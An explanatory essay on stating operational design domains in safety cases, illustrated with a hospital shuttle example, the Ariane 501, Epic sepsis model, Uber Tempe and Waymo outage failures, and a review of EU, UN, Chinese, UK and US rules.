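# Stating the operational design domain in AI safety cases

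## What a safety case claims and where operating conditions enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to open a service to the public, and a regulator, an auditor or a board of directors reads it before deciding. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work safely, such as certain roads in certain weather at certain hours. The term comes from driverless vehicles, but medicine, rail and defence use the same idea under other names. Every safety case depends on such conditions, whether or not it states them.

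Safety cases were developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, companies in those industries used to show safety by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push anyone to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

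### The environment is part of the claim

Engineers in other fields tend to borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current version of what is commonly known as Standard 00-56. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, together with a body of evidence, that gives readers convincing, understandable and valid grounds for regarding a system as "safe for a given application in a given environment". AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes the same definition for AI systems and explains it as safety "within a particular training or deployment context".

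Without the phrase about application and environment, the claim becomes "the system is safe", which is either a far stronger claim (safe for any purpose, anywhere) or no clear claim at all. The UK Ministry of Defence defines the operating environment broadly, as all the external conditions, natural or induced, that act on a system at a given moment. It also warns that a normal function can become hazardous when somebody takes the system into a new environment, so a hazard can arise without anything breaking.

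In an invented example, a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry patients and staff around its campus, making 200 trips a day on a 6 km route. In the safety case, the developer claims that the shuttle will have fewer than one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 trips. A safety-relevant failure is any event in which the shuttle's behaviour could have injured somebody, whether or not it did. The shuttle makes 73,000 trips a year, so the claim allows an average of just over seven such failures a year.

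Is the claim true? Suppose that in dry weather and light rain the shuttle has 0.5 failures per 10,000 trips, and that in heavier rain, with spray on the sensors and longer stopping distances, it has 8. Then the claim is comfortably true of the first kind of trip and badly false of the second. For the service as a whole, the answer depends on the mix. Write f(c) for the chance of a failure on a trip in conditions c, and w(c) for the share of trips that take place in those conditions. The claim is then

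Σ w(c) · f(c) < 1/10,000

and until somebody fixes which conditions the sum runs over, and how often each occurs, the left-hand side is not a number. If 20 of the 200 daily trips run in heavier rain, averaged over the year, the rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 per 10,000, and the claim is false. With 13 such trips a day the rate is 0.99 and the claim is true. With 14 it is 1.03 and the claim is false again. The vehicle is the same in all three cases.

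The unqualified sentence has a truth value if it means "in whatever conditions the shuttle happens to meet", which a developer could argue is the obvious default reading. But the developer is then also making a claim about the local weather and the hospital's future timetable, probably without evidence for either. Because the sentence doesn't state its conditions, one reviewer could approve it thinking it was about fair weather and another thinking it was about the whole year, and neither would notice that they disagreed.

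### Where a condition goes in the argument

A safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test logs, failure analyses or inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can settle each one. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth part, scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid. A reviewer needs the scope whether it appears beside the claim, as in their list, or inside it, as in Standard 00-56.

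Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. The most popular notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A circle, called a solution, refers to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram describes the strategy, the step of reasoning from a goal to its sub-goals. The claim about the shuttle's failure rate would go in the top rectangle. Below it might be a goal such as "the shuttle gives way to pedestrians at every crossing", and below that a circle referring to the log of the crossing tests. SCSC notes that drawing an argument does not make it true.

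SCSC also holds that one can assert a claim only "in a specified context". GSN has three places to put a condition, such as a rain limit of 2.5 mm an hour.

The developer can attach an operating condition, such as "operation in rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour", to the top goal as context. The context limits the scope of that goal and everything beneath it, which makes the claim narrower and easier to support.

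The developer can instead record an assumption, such as "the hospital suspends the service when rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour". SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. The developer takes it as true, and if it is false, the argument that rests on it fails. Making an assumption can be reasonable when someone else controls the matter. Adelard, which makes software for writing safety cases, describes assumptions as a way to mark points that another party has to settle. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, suggests them when System A is safe only if System B is in a certain configuration.

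The third choice is to turn the condition into a claim, such as "the shuttle detects rain above 2.5 mm an hour and stops at the next safe place", and prove it. Like any other goal, this claim needs its own evidence, perhaps from tests of the rain sensor. Assumptions and claims are more alike than their different shapes in a GSN diagram suggest. When SCSC translates GSN into a more formal model, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim labelled "assumed".

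Context is the ambiguous element. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) found that readers could interpret a context element in at least three ways. Suppose the shuttle's top goal has "route map, version 3" attached. This may be a promise that the shuttle will run only on that route, a way of identifying which service the argument is about, or a pointer to a document for reference. Only the promise can turn out false, so only the promise needs checking. If a reviewer reads a pointer as a promise, nobody has checked that the shuttle will keep to the route, and Graydon worries that people will then trust the main safety claim more than they should.

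### The operational design domain

The standard source for the term ODD is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary that the car industry uses for driving automation. It defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions in which a given automated driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Those conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and certain kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. *J3016* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Because an ODD can belong to a single feature, one car may have several, such as one for motorway driving and another for self-parking.

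ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) describes the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which the developer designed the system to operate safely. A safety case needs this definition, because one that says only that the system was designed to "function" in those conditions is too weak.

The limits usually have an engineering reason. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins traces them to what the vehicle can perceive (a camera may do badly in bright, low sun) and how well it can act (water or ice lengthens the stopping distance). Making the limits explicit narrows the safety claim, but it also gives the developer more to show. The vehicle has to be safe inside the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by stopping or handing over to a driver.

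Other fields have their own words for conditions that play a similar part.

| Field | Usual term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Operational design domain | Where, when and in what traffic and weather the system may drive | One military base, in daylight, up to 25 mph (SAE International) |
| Medicine | Intended use | The purpose, the patients and the setting | An insulin pump for routine use, with set patient types and usage environments (Graydon) |
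| Rail | Application condition | What the installer or operator must do for the supplier's safety case to hold | A signalling unit that must sit in a cabinet within a set temperature range (invented) |
| General-purpose AI | Scope, or deployment context | Who can use the model, how, and with which safeguards | Access through a programming interface for anyone with a free account (Buhl and colleagues) |

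These terms match only loosely, because an ODD mostly describes surroundings, an intended use starts from a purpose, and a rail application condition is a demand on another company. Still, in each row the safety argument holds only if the entry in the last column does.

### Four things that people confuse

At the hospital, "the conditions the shuttle runs in" could mean any of four things.

The target operational domain is ISO's term for the environment the owner wants served. The hospital would like a shuttle every day of the year, in all weather.

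The ODD describes the shuttle rather than the campus. Suppose the developer designed the shuttle for rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour and ice-free roads. ISO observes that the target domain is often larger than the ODD, and that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain. A few lines later, it expects the ODD of any vehicle working in a target domain to include all of that domain. These remarks can be reconciled if the first describes what buyers tend to get and the second what they are entitled to ask for. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to deal with the extra risk. ISO adds to the confusion by using "ODD definition" both for a city council's statement of what it wants to buy and for a manufacturer's statement of what its vehicle can do.

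The stated conditions are the part of the ODD, and of the rules for using the system, that the developer has written in the safety case. Leaving out a limit commits the developer to more, because it makes the stated conditions wider. Suppose the shuttle's safety case includes the rain limit but omits the ice limit. On a dry, frosty morning the shuttle is outside its ODD but inside its stated conditions, and nobody could discover this by reading the safety case.

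Actual deployment comes last and covers all the conditions the shuttle meets over months of service. ISO has a term only for the conditions at the present moment, which it calls the current operational domain.

Coverage is the share of actual deployment that falls inside the stated conditions, so it has to count trips rather than kinds of condition. (Hawkins uses "coverage" to mean how well a dataset represents the ODD.) Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* builds a small domain from three types of road and two times of day, which gives six combinations. If a developer states five of them, but half the journeys happen in the sixth, such as a rural road at night, coverage is only 50%. The operational profile, w(c) in the earlier formula, is how often each kind of condition occurs in use.

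The shuttle makes 20 of its 200 daily trips in heavier rain, so the stated conditions cover 90% of trips. If the service runs in all weather, the other 10% produce about 5.8 of the 9.1 failures expected in a year, or nearly two thirds. The service then misses its target even though the claim is true inside the stated conditions.

A fifth term, assumed condition, overlaps with these four and means any condition that the safety argument depends on, written or not. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, hold that every safety case should describe the domain in which the system will operate, and note that safety engineers make assumptions about what could happen there. Some of these assumptions are easy to write and check, such as a temperature range that a simple sensor can monitor. Others are hard even to notice. For example, the shuttle may have passed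 its crossing tests only because the hospital's gardeners keep the hedge by the crossing short. If so, the safety argument depends on their trimming, which the safety case probably does not mention.

Nobody can list every operating condition, so anyone who writes a safety case must decide which ones to include and how precisely to describe each. Hawkins points out that a condition missing from the ODD may be left out of the assurance work and later turn out to be a hazard, but also that a very detailed description can become too large to use. The shuttle's developer, for example, has to decide whether to include the hedge along with the rain and the ice, and whether "light rain" is precise enough or the text needs a figure in millimetres.

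## What goes wrong when conditions stay unwritten

The example of the hospital's hedge is invented, but a similar oversight caused a real rocket to break up. A condition can be missing from a safety case because nobody noticed it, because somebody knew it but did not record it, or because somebody recorded it where the next team did not look. Four failures, from spaceflight, medicine and driverless cars, show how each of these happens and how much a written statement would have helped.

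### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's movement and orientation. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

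One part of that software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the ground crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the unit. This was useful once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

The alignment function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

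The engineers assumed that horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range while the alignment function ran. They came close to writing this down when they looked for every conversion that might fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three because they believed that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision, but the Inquiry Board found no justification for it in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

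The Inquiry Board thought that declaring the unit's limits would have exposed the mismatch that led to the rocket's loss. It was probably right, since the check only requires comparing two numbers. Writing the trajectory into the specification would also have led to a test. Its omission was the main reason nobody tested the unit against the new flight path, and a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault. However, the engineers had not fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off, so they would have needed more analysis before they could write a correct limit.

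Another assumption, that the two units would not fail for the same reason, would have been harder to correct by writing it down. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, because the twin unit can take over, but not if both units run the same faulty software. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture in which engineers considered software correct until somebody showed it to be at fault. Reviewers might have approved the assumption even in writing, because they all believed it.

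### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs and kill, and it is easier to treat if caught early. Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and by 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

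In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

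Most of the dispute that followed was about definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic told the medical news outlet Contagion in a statement that this approach "casts a wide net" and so produces more false positives. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

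Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Epic's figure measures how well the model identifies patients at about the time clinicians recognise their sepsis. A hospital that wants an early warning needs accurate predictions before then. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured the difference on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 using only scores from before any sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis. Some of the drop may come from the thinner data available early in a stay, but on these figures the model did no better than chance before doctors had begun to act.

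Epic knew its own definition, and Singh's team was able to find out what it was, but nobody could work it out from the accuracy figure. A sentence beside the figure would have warned buyers, though not all would have acted on it. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, according to figures from Epic in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. By then the evidence against it came from more than one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

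Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Epic replaced the billing codes with a standard clinical definition and now trains the model on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. The AUROC also still depends on what one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when each individual score does.

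Epic also stated with the second version that scores in a patient's first hour are unreliable unless a blood count is available. Because Epic stated this condition, Wong, Currey and colleagues could work out how many patients fell outside it. Among patients with sepsis, 10% at Emory, in Atlanta, and 30% at Michigan met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them in time. A hospital can act on such a figure, for instance by speeding up its blood tests.

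### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

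Uber's written limits for its tests in the area allowed the cars to drive at up to 45 mph, day or night, on urban and rural roads, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software would engage only on routes Uber had already mapped. These limits look like a reasonable ODD, but they do not mention pedestrians.

They did appear in the software, which predicted where people and vehicles would go partly by giving each a typical goal. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still predict from the person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each switch. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.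 Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

So the design assumed, in effect, that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Many people at Uber knew that pedestrians do not always do so. Uber trained new operators on a closed course where motorised dummies moved into the road away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during tests, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

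If someone had written "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" in a list of operating conditions, anyone from the training department could have said that it was false. Uber would then have had to change the software, choose other roads or rely on the operator in the driver's seat. But it was already relying on the operator, so management might well have signed a statement that "the operator will deal with pedestrians outside crosswalks" and carried on.

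That would have replaced one doubtful assumption with another. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Uber had a written rule against using phones, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking it, so this was partly a failure of enforcement. In the autumn of 2017 it had also cut the crew from two people to one. A reviewer who saw both the gap in the software and the reliance on a lone operator would have had good grounds to object. Uber might not have listened, since it had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

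After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision. Uber had also changed several other things, including the one-second delay, so the simulation does not show how much the assumption about crosswalks contributed to the crash.

### The San Francisco power cut

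On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

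Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some of them, the software asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said, in a passage quoted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, that the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

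The assumed condition concerned the whole fleet and its staff. If the cars send r requests a minute, and each takes t minutes to answer, then n remote workers can keep up only if

r · t ≤ n

Suppose the hospital's shuttle service has one remote worker, who needs two minutes for each request. The 200 daily trips are spread over 16 hours, or 12.5 an hour. On a normal day the worker gets a handful of requests. In a power cut, if every trip meets three dark traffic signals and the software sends a request at each, the worker gets 37.5 requests an hour, or 75 minutes of work in every 60. Shuttles begin to queue at the junctions, although each is in a situation its designers planned for.

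A list of conditions for a single vehicle would not have revealed this, since by Waymo's account its cars could handle dark traffic signals. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He noted that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. That is sensible for one car but works badly when many do it at once. According to the Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, and an operator who treats each car as independent may find it hard to clear the jam.

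Waymo said the outage had exposed weaknesses in processes it designed early in its deployment, according to the trade publication IoT Insider. This suggests that a condition held when the service was small and that nobody checked it again as the service grew. Someone at Waymo may have raised the staffing limit internally, but nothing the company said in public indicates that. Writing the limit down would have helped if someone had then compared it with the demand on a bad day. Waymo updated the cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reported, and revised its emergency procedures. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how companies use remote assistance.

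### Which failures a written condition can cure

Tempe is the clearest example of a condition that people knew but did not record. This kind of omission is the easiest to fix, because someone already knows the condition and it takes only a sentence to write down. Uber's trainers knew about pedestrians, and the hospital's gardeners know that they trim the hedge, but neither group writes the safety argument, so someone has to ask them. The written condition also has to reach someone with the power to stop the tests.

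On Ariane, and more loosely with Epic's first model, someone had settled the condition, but the people who later depended on it did not see it. Ariane already had too many documents, so adding more would not have helped. A useful statement of the condition has to be in the document that the next team must read, in terms they can check against their own plans, such as a maximum velocity for a rocket or a definition of sepsis next to an accuracy figure. The Inquiry Board recommended that reviewers see every restriction on the use of equipment, and that engineers give the documents justifying their software the same attention as the code.

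The power cut probably belongs with the conditions that nobody noticed. Writing conditions down helps least with these, because nobody can write down a condition they have not thought of. It may still help indirectly, if an engineer who has to write "a remote worker answers within 30 seconds" stops to wonder when that would be false. There are more systematic ways to find such conditions, but they take more work than filling in a form.

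The sorting is rough, because a team can record a decision and still fail to notice the condition that makes it safe. On Ariane, the partners knew that they had left a variable unprotected, but they had not noticed how a faster rocket would affect it.

### The hindsight objection

After any accident, somebody can write the condition that would have prevented it, but beforehand it would have been one of thousands, most of them about things that never go wrong. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the head of the European Space Agency said after the Ariane failure, "Somebody should have found the error." But the inertial unit had already flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, and the Inquiry Board conceded that reviewers on such a programme deal with thousands of potential failures and that errors of this type are not easy to detect. The four cases here are also a biased sample, because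 people study them only because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the unwritten conditions that held, or the written ones that everybody ignored.

The selection problem is real, and four failures cannot show how often a written condition prevents an accident. The rest of the objection is weaker, because the Ariane engineers, Uber and Epic already knew enough to write their conditions down without foreseeing an accident. The Ariane engineers had a list of seven variables, not thousands, and left three unprotected, so recording the reasons would have taken three lines. Uber had a training course about the pedestrians its software did not expect, and Epic had its own definition of sepsis.

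Waymo is the hardest case for this reply. It knew that traffic signals fail, that its cars sometimes request help and how many people it had to answer, but somebody still had to put these three facts together. Waymo did not need to list every event that might affect a whole city at once, which a sceptic could call hopeless. It only needed to state what its service depended on, and such conditions are far fewer than the events that could break them. A limit on how many requests its staff can answer covers a power cut, an earthquake and a street festival, just as a limit on horizontal velocity covers any new rocket.

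## What standards and regulators require to be written

To get EU approval for a driverless shuttle, a developer must write down the shuttle's ODD. Elsewhere the duty is weaker, newer or still in draft, and the rules differ on how precise the conditions must be and who can read them. Some of these rules would have at least partly exposed the omissions behind the Ariane, Tempe and San Francisco failures.

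### Approval in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force and covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a predefined route or while parking, so the hospital's shuttle would qualify. The manufacturer applies to a national authority for type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the same design.

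The manufacturer chooses the ODD and must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" inside it. Risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Because the comparison is limited to the ODD, the manufacturer of a shuttle that does not run in snow cannot make it look safe by counting human drivers' crashes in snow.

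Among other things, the manufacturer's file must state:

- the maximum speed, the type of road, the countries or areas, and the road and weather conditions in which the vehicle may drive
- any equipment outside the vehicle, and any operator on board or at a distance, that safe operation depends on
- every variable that the system senses or takes as an input, with its working range
- the situations in which the vehicle requests help from an operator, and what happens if a request fails

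The Ariane engineers never wrote down a working range for one of their inputs, horizontal velocity. The clause on failed requests nearly covers the problem that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, but it concerns one vehicle and its operator, so a developer could answer it fully without working out how many requests might arrive at once.

The European Commission also rules out the assumption in Uber's software that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Its sample list of events for analysing an ODD includes people crossing elsewhere. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. Manufacturers may replace some of these standard values with their own, but they must then document the assumptions behind them and support them with data from vehicles in service. Uber was still testing a prototype, so an approval rule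 might not have applied to it.

The vehicle has to recognise when it is leaving its ODD. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. Ice on the road is not listed, but the list is open-ended and the vehicle must respond when any condition of its ODD fails. If the developer writes "ice-free roads" into the ODD, the shuttle therefore needs some way to tell that a road is icy. If the developer leaves ice out, the authority can ask for evidence that the shuttle is safe on icy roads. But the authority checks the safety argument by sampling it, so somebody still has to notice that ice is missing.

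The vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre at the edge of the ODD by stopping in the safest possible place, normally with braking no harder than 4 m/s². It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The shuttle makes 20 of its 200 daily trips in heavier rain, so it could have to halt or cancel 20 trips on an average day. The approval tests must also confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many of these stops. This gives the developer some reason to consider how many of the shuttle's operating conditions the ODD covers.

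The restrictions then go into an operating manual, along with the maintenance that safe operation requires. Trimming the hospital's hedge would belong there, though nobody had thought of it. The manufacturer must make the manual available to the owner, the company running the service, any operators and the relevant national authorities. This requirement does not cover passengers, although the manual is supposed to include instructions for them.

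### Named places and local services

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's non-binding guidance, lets a manufacturer define an ODD by listing streets or by describing the kind of street, but the manufacturer has to justify the choice to the authority. Either way, the evidence must show that the vehicle complies in the actual locations included. If a hospital extends a vehicle's route to a new clinic across the road, the manufacturer has to have the approval amended, possibly after more tests. Nobody should need to repeat the verification within the locations already approved.

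Type approval covers the ODD that the manufacturer declares and does not consider the hospital's timetable. An authority could approve a shuttle for light rain without anyone asking how often it rains harder on that campus. Ciuffo and colleagues point to a second check that could catch this. Depending on national law, the authority responsible for local transport may ask the operator to show that the whole service is safe, including how it will handle the conditions it can reasonably expect. Ciuffo and colleagues also encourage manufacturers, operators and authorities to compare the approved ODD with local conditions early. That is sensible, but whether anyone is required to do it varies by country.

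The newest EU text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), covers cars that park themselves. It lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for these cars, though not for other driverless vehicles, in return for more specific rules. Manufacturers must set a maximum speed that suits the parking area and is no higher than 30 km/h, and specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to.

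The parking rules also treat the people in the car as part of the ODD. If the manufacturer's ODD excludes occupants, the car must be unable to park itself with a person or animal inside. A car that only appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed that it is still within it. The operating manual must set out a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The hospital could use such a process whenever it plans building work beside the route, but the Commission requires one only in the parking rules.

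### The UN regulation

The UN's draft Regulation 185, which several outlets announced in the summer of 2026 as the first global rules for driverless vehicles, is still a draft in December 2026 and cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June, at the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, the text will be adopted and take effect the same day.

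According to UN News (2026), an automated vehicle will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers will have to monitor and report its performance after launch. *Information on the amendments introduced*, a drafting record on the document-collection website GlobalAutoRegs, describes the approach as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting than on strict tests with a pass mark. The forum also drafted a companion global technical regulation for countries with other approval systems, and the law firm Sidley notes that this draft emphasises defining the ODD.

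With fewer fixed tests, more depends on how well the manufacturer describes the operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics that the first versions of the UN texts did not address. One manufacturer could therefore write "light rain" and another "up to 2.5 mm an hour". This gap matters more in a UN regulation than in a national one because the countries in the agreement recognise each other's approvals, so an authority may have to accept a vehicle whose limits another country's engineers assessed.

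Guidance on interpreting the texts may fill part of the gap. The experts could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In the autumn they were still discussing basic points about the edge of the ODD. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises open questions about what a vehicle should do and record after it leaves its ODD. Another British paper, from October, suggests new requirements for vehicles that expect remote support and do not get it, as happened in San Francisco.

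### China's checklist

China has gone further than the EU or the UN in fixing the list of conditions. Its standard GB/T 45312-2025 replaces the ODD with the broader "design operating conditions", which cover the people in the vehicle and the vehicle's own state as well as its surroundings. *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), a motoring column on the Chinese web portal Sina, explains how the standard works.

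The part on surroundings is detailed enough to include potholes, ruts, loose gravel, manhole covers and temporary roadworks. It grades the weather numerically. The first level of poor visibility, for example, is more than 200 m and up to 500 m. The part on people applies to systems that may hand over to a driver, and covers the driver's attention, posture and seat belt. The part on the vehicle covers its speed and acceleration and the condition of its sensors and maps.

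The manufacturer must declare each condition on the list "permitted" or "not permitted". If a condition is permitted, the system must recognise it and keep driving normally. If it is not permitted, the system must refuse to start or must exit safely.

The main advantage of the list is that a manufacturer has to address every item on it, so it cannot leave out ice, for example, by accident. Including the driver also helps, because an inattentive operator like Uber's would then be a condition outside the stated limits, which the car would have to detect and act on.

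The checklist in a standard for all of China, though, is unlikely to have an entry for a hedge beside one hospital crossing. A manufacturer that marks a condition "permitted" is also promising that the car can handle it, without giving evidence. 车圈寻访社 interprets the declaration mainly as a statement of what the manufacturer accepts liability for, since manufacturers answer for traffic violations while a Level 3 system (one that may hand back to a driver) is active. That liability gives them a reason to permit fewer conditions, which is good for safety as long as the car stays within them.

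GB/T standards are recommended. A mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, followed on 30 July 2026, as SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports. It sets safety requirements for Level 3 systems and for Level 4 systems, which need no driver to take over, but it does not cover automatic parking. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Level 3 car will have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if its driver does not take over when required.

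### Britain and the United States

Great Britain has so far published principles but no list of what must be written. Ministers will use the government's draft Statement of Safety Principles when they authorise a self-driving vehicle and when they assess the whole fleet each year. By law, the statement must aim for the safety of a "careful and competent" human driver, a higher standard than that of the average driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers whose firm responded to the consultation, count ten principles, including that designers should account for the particular territory where the vehicle will operate.

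The draft also covers "operating within defined limits", according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go with it. This request seems right for operating limits in particular, because a principle that a vehicle should stay within its limits is hard to enforce until someone specifies what a statement of limits has to contain.

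In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is only updating voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long call for comments on 31 July 2026. The guidance's possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks, but none has the ODD in its title.

### Two levels of conditions for machine learning

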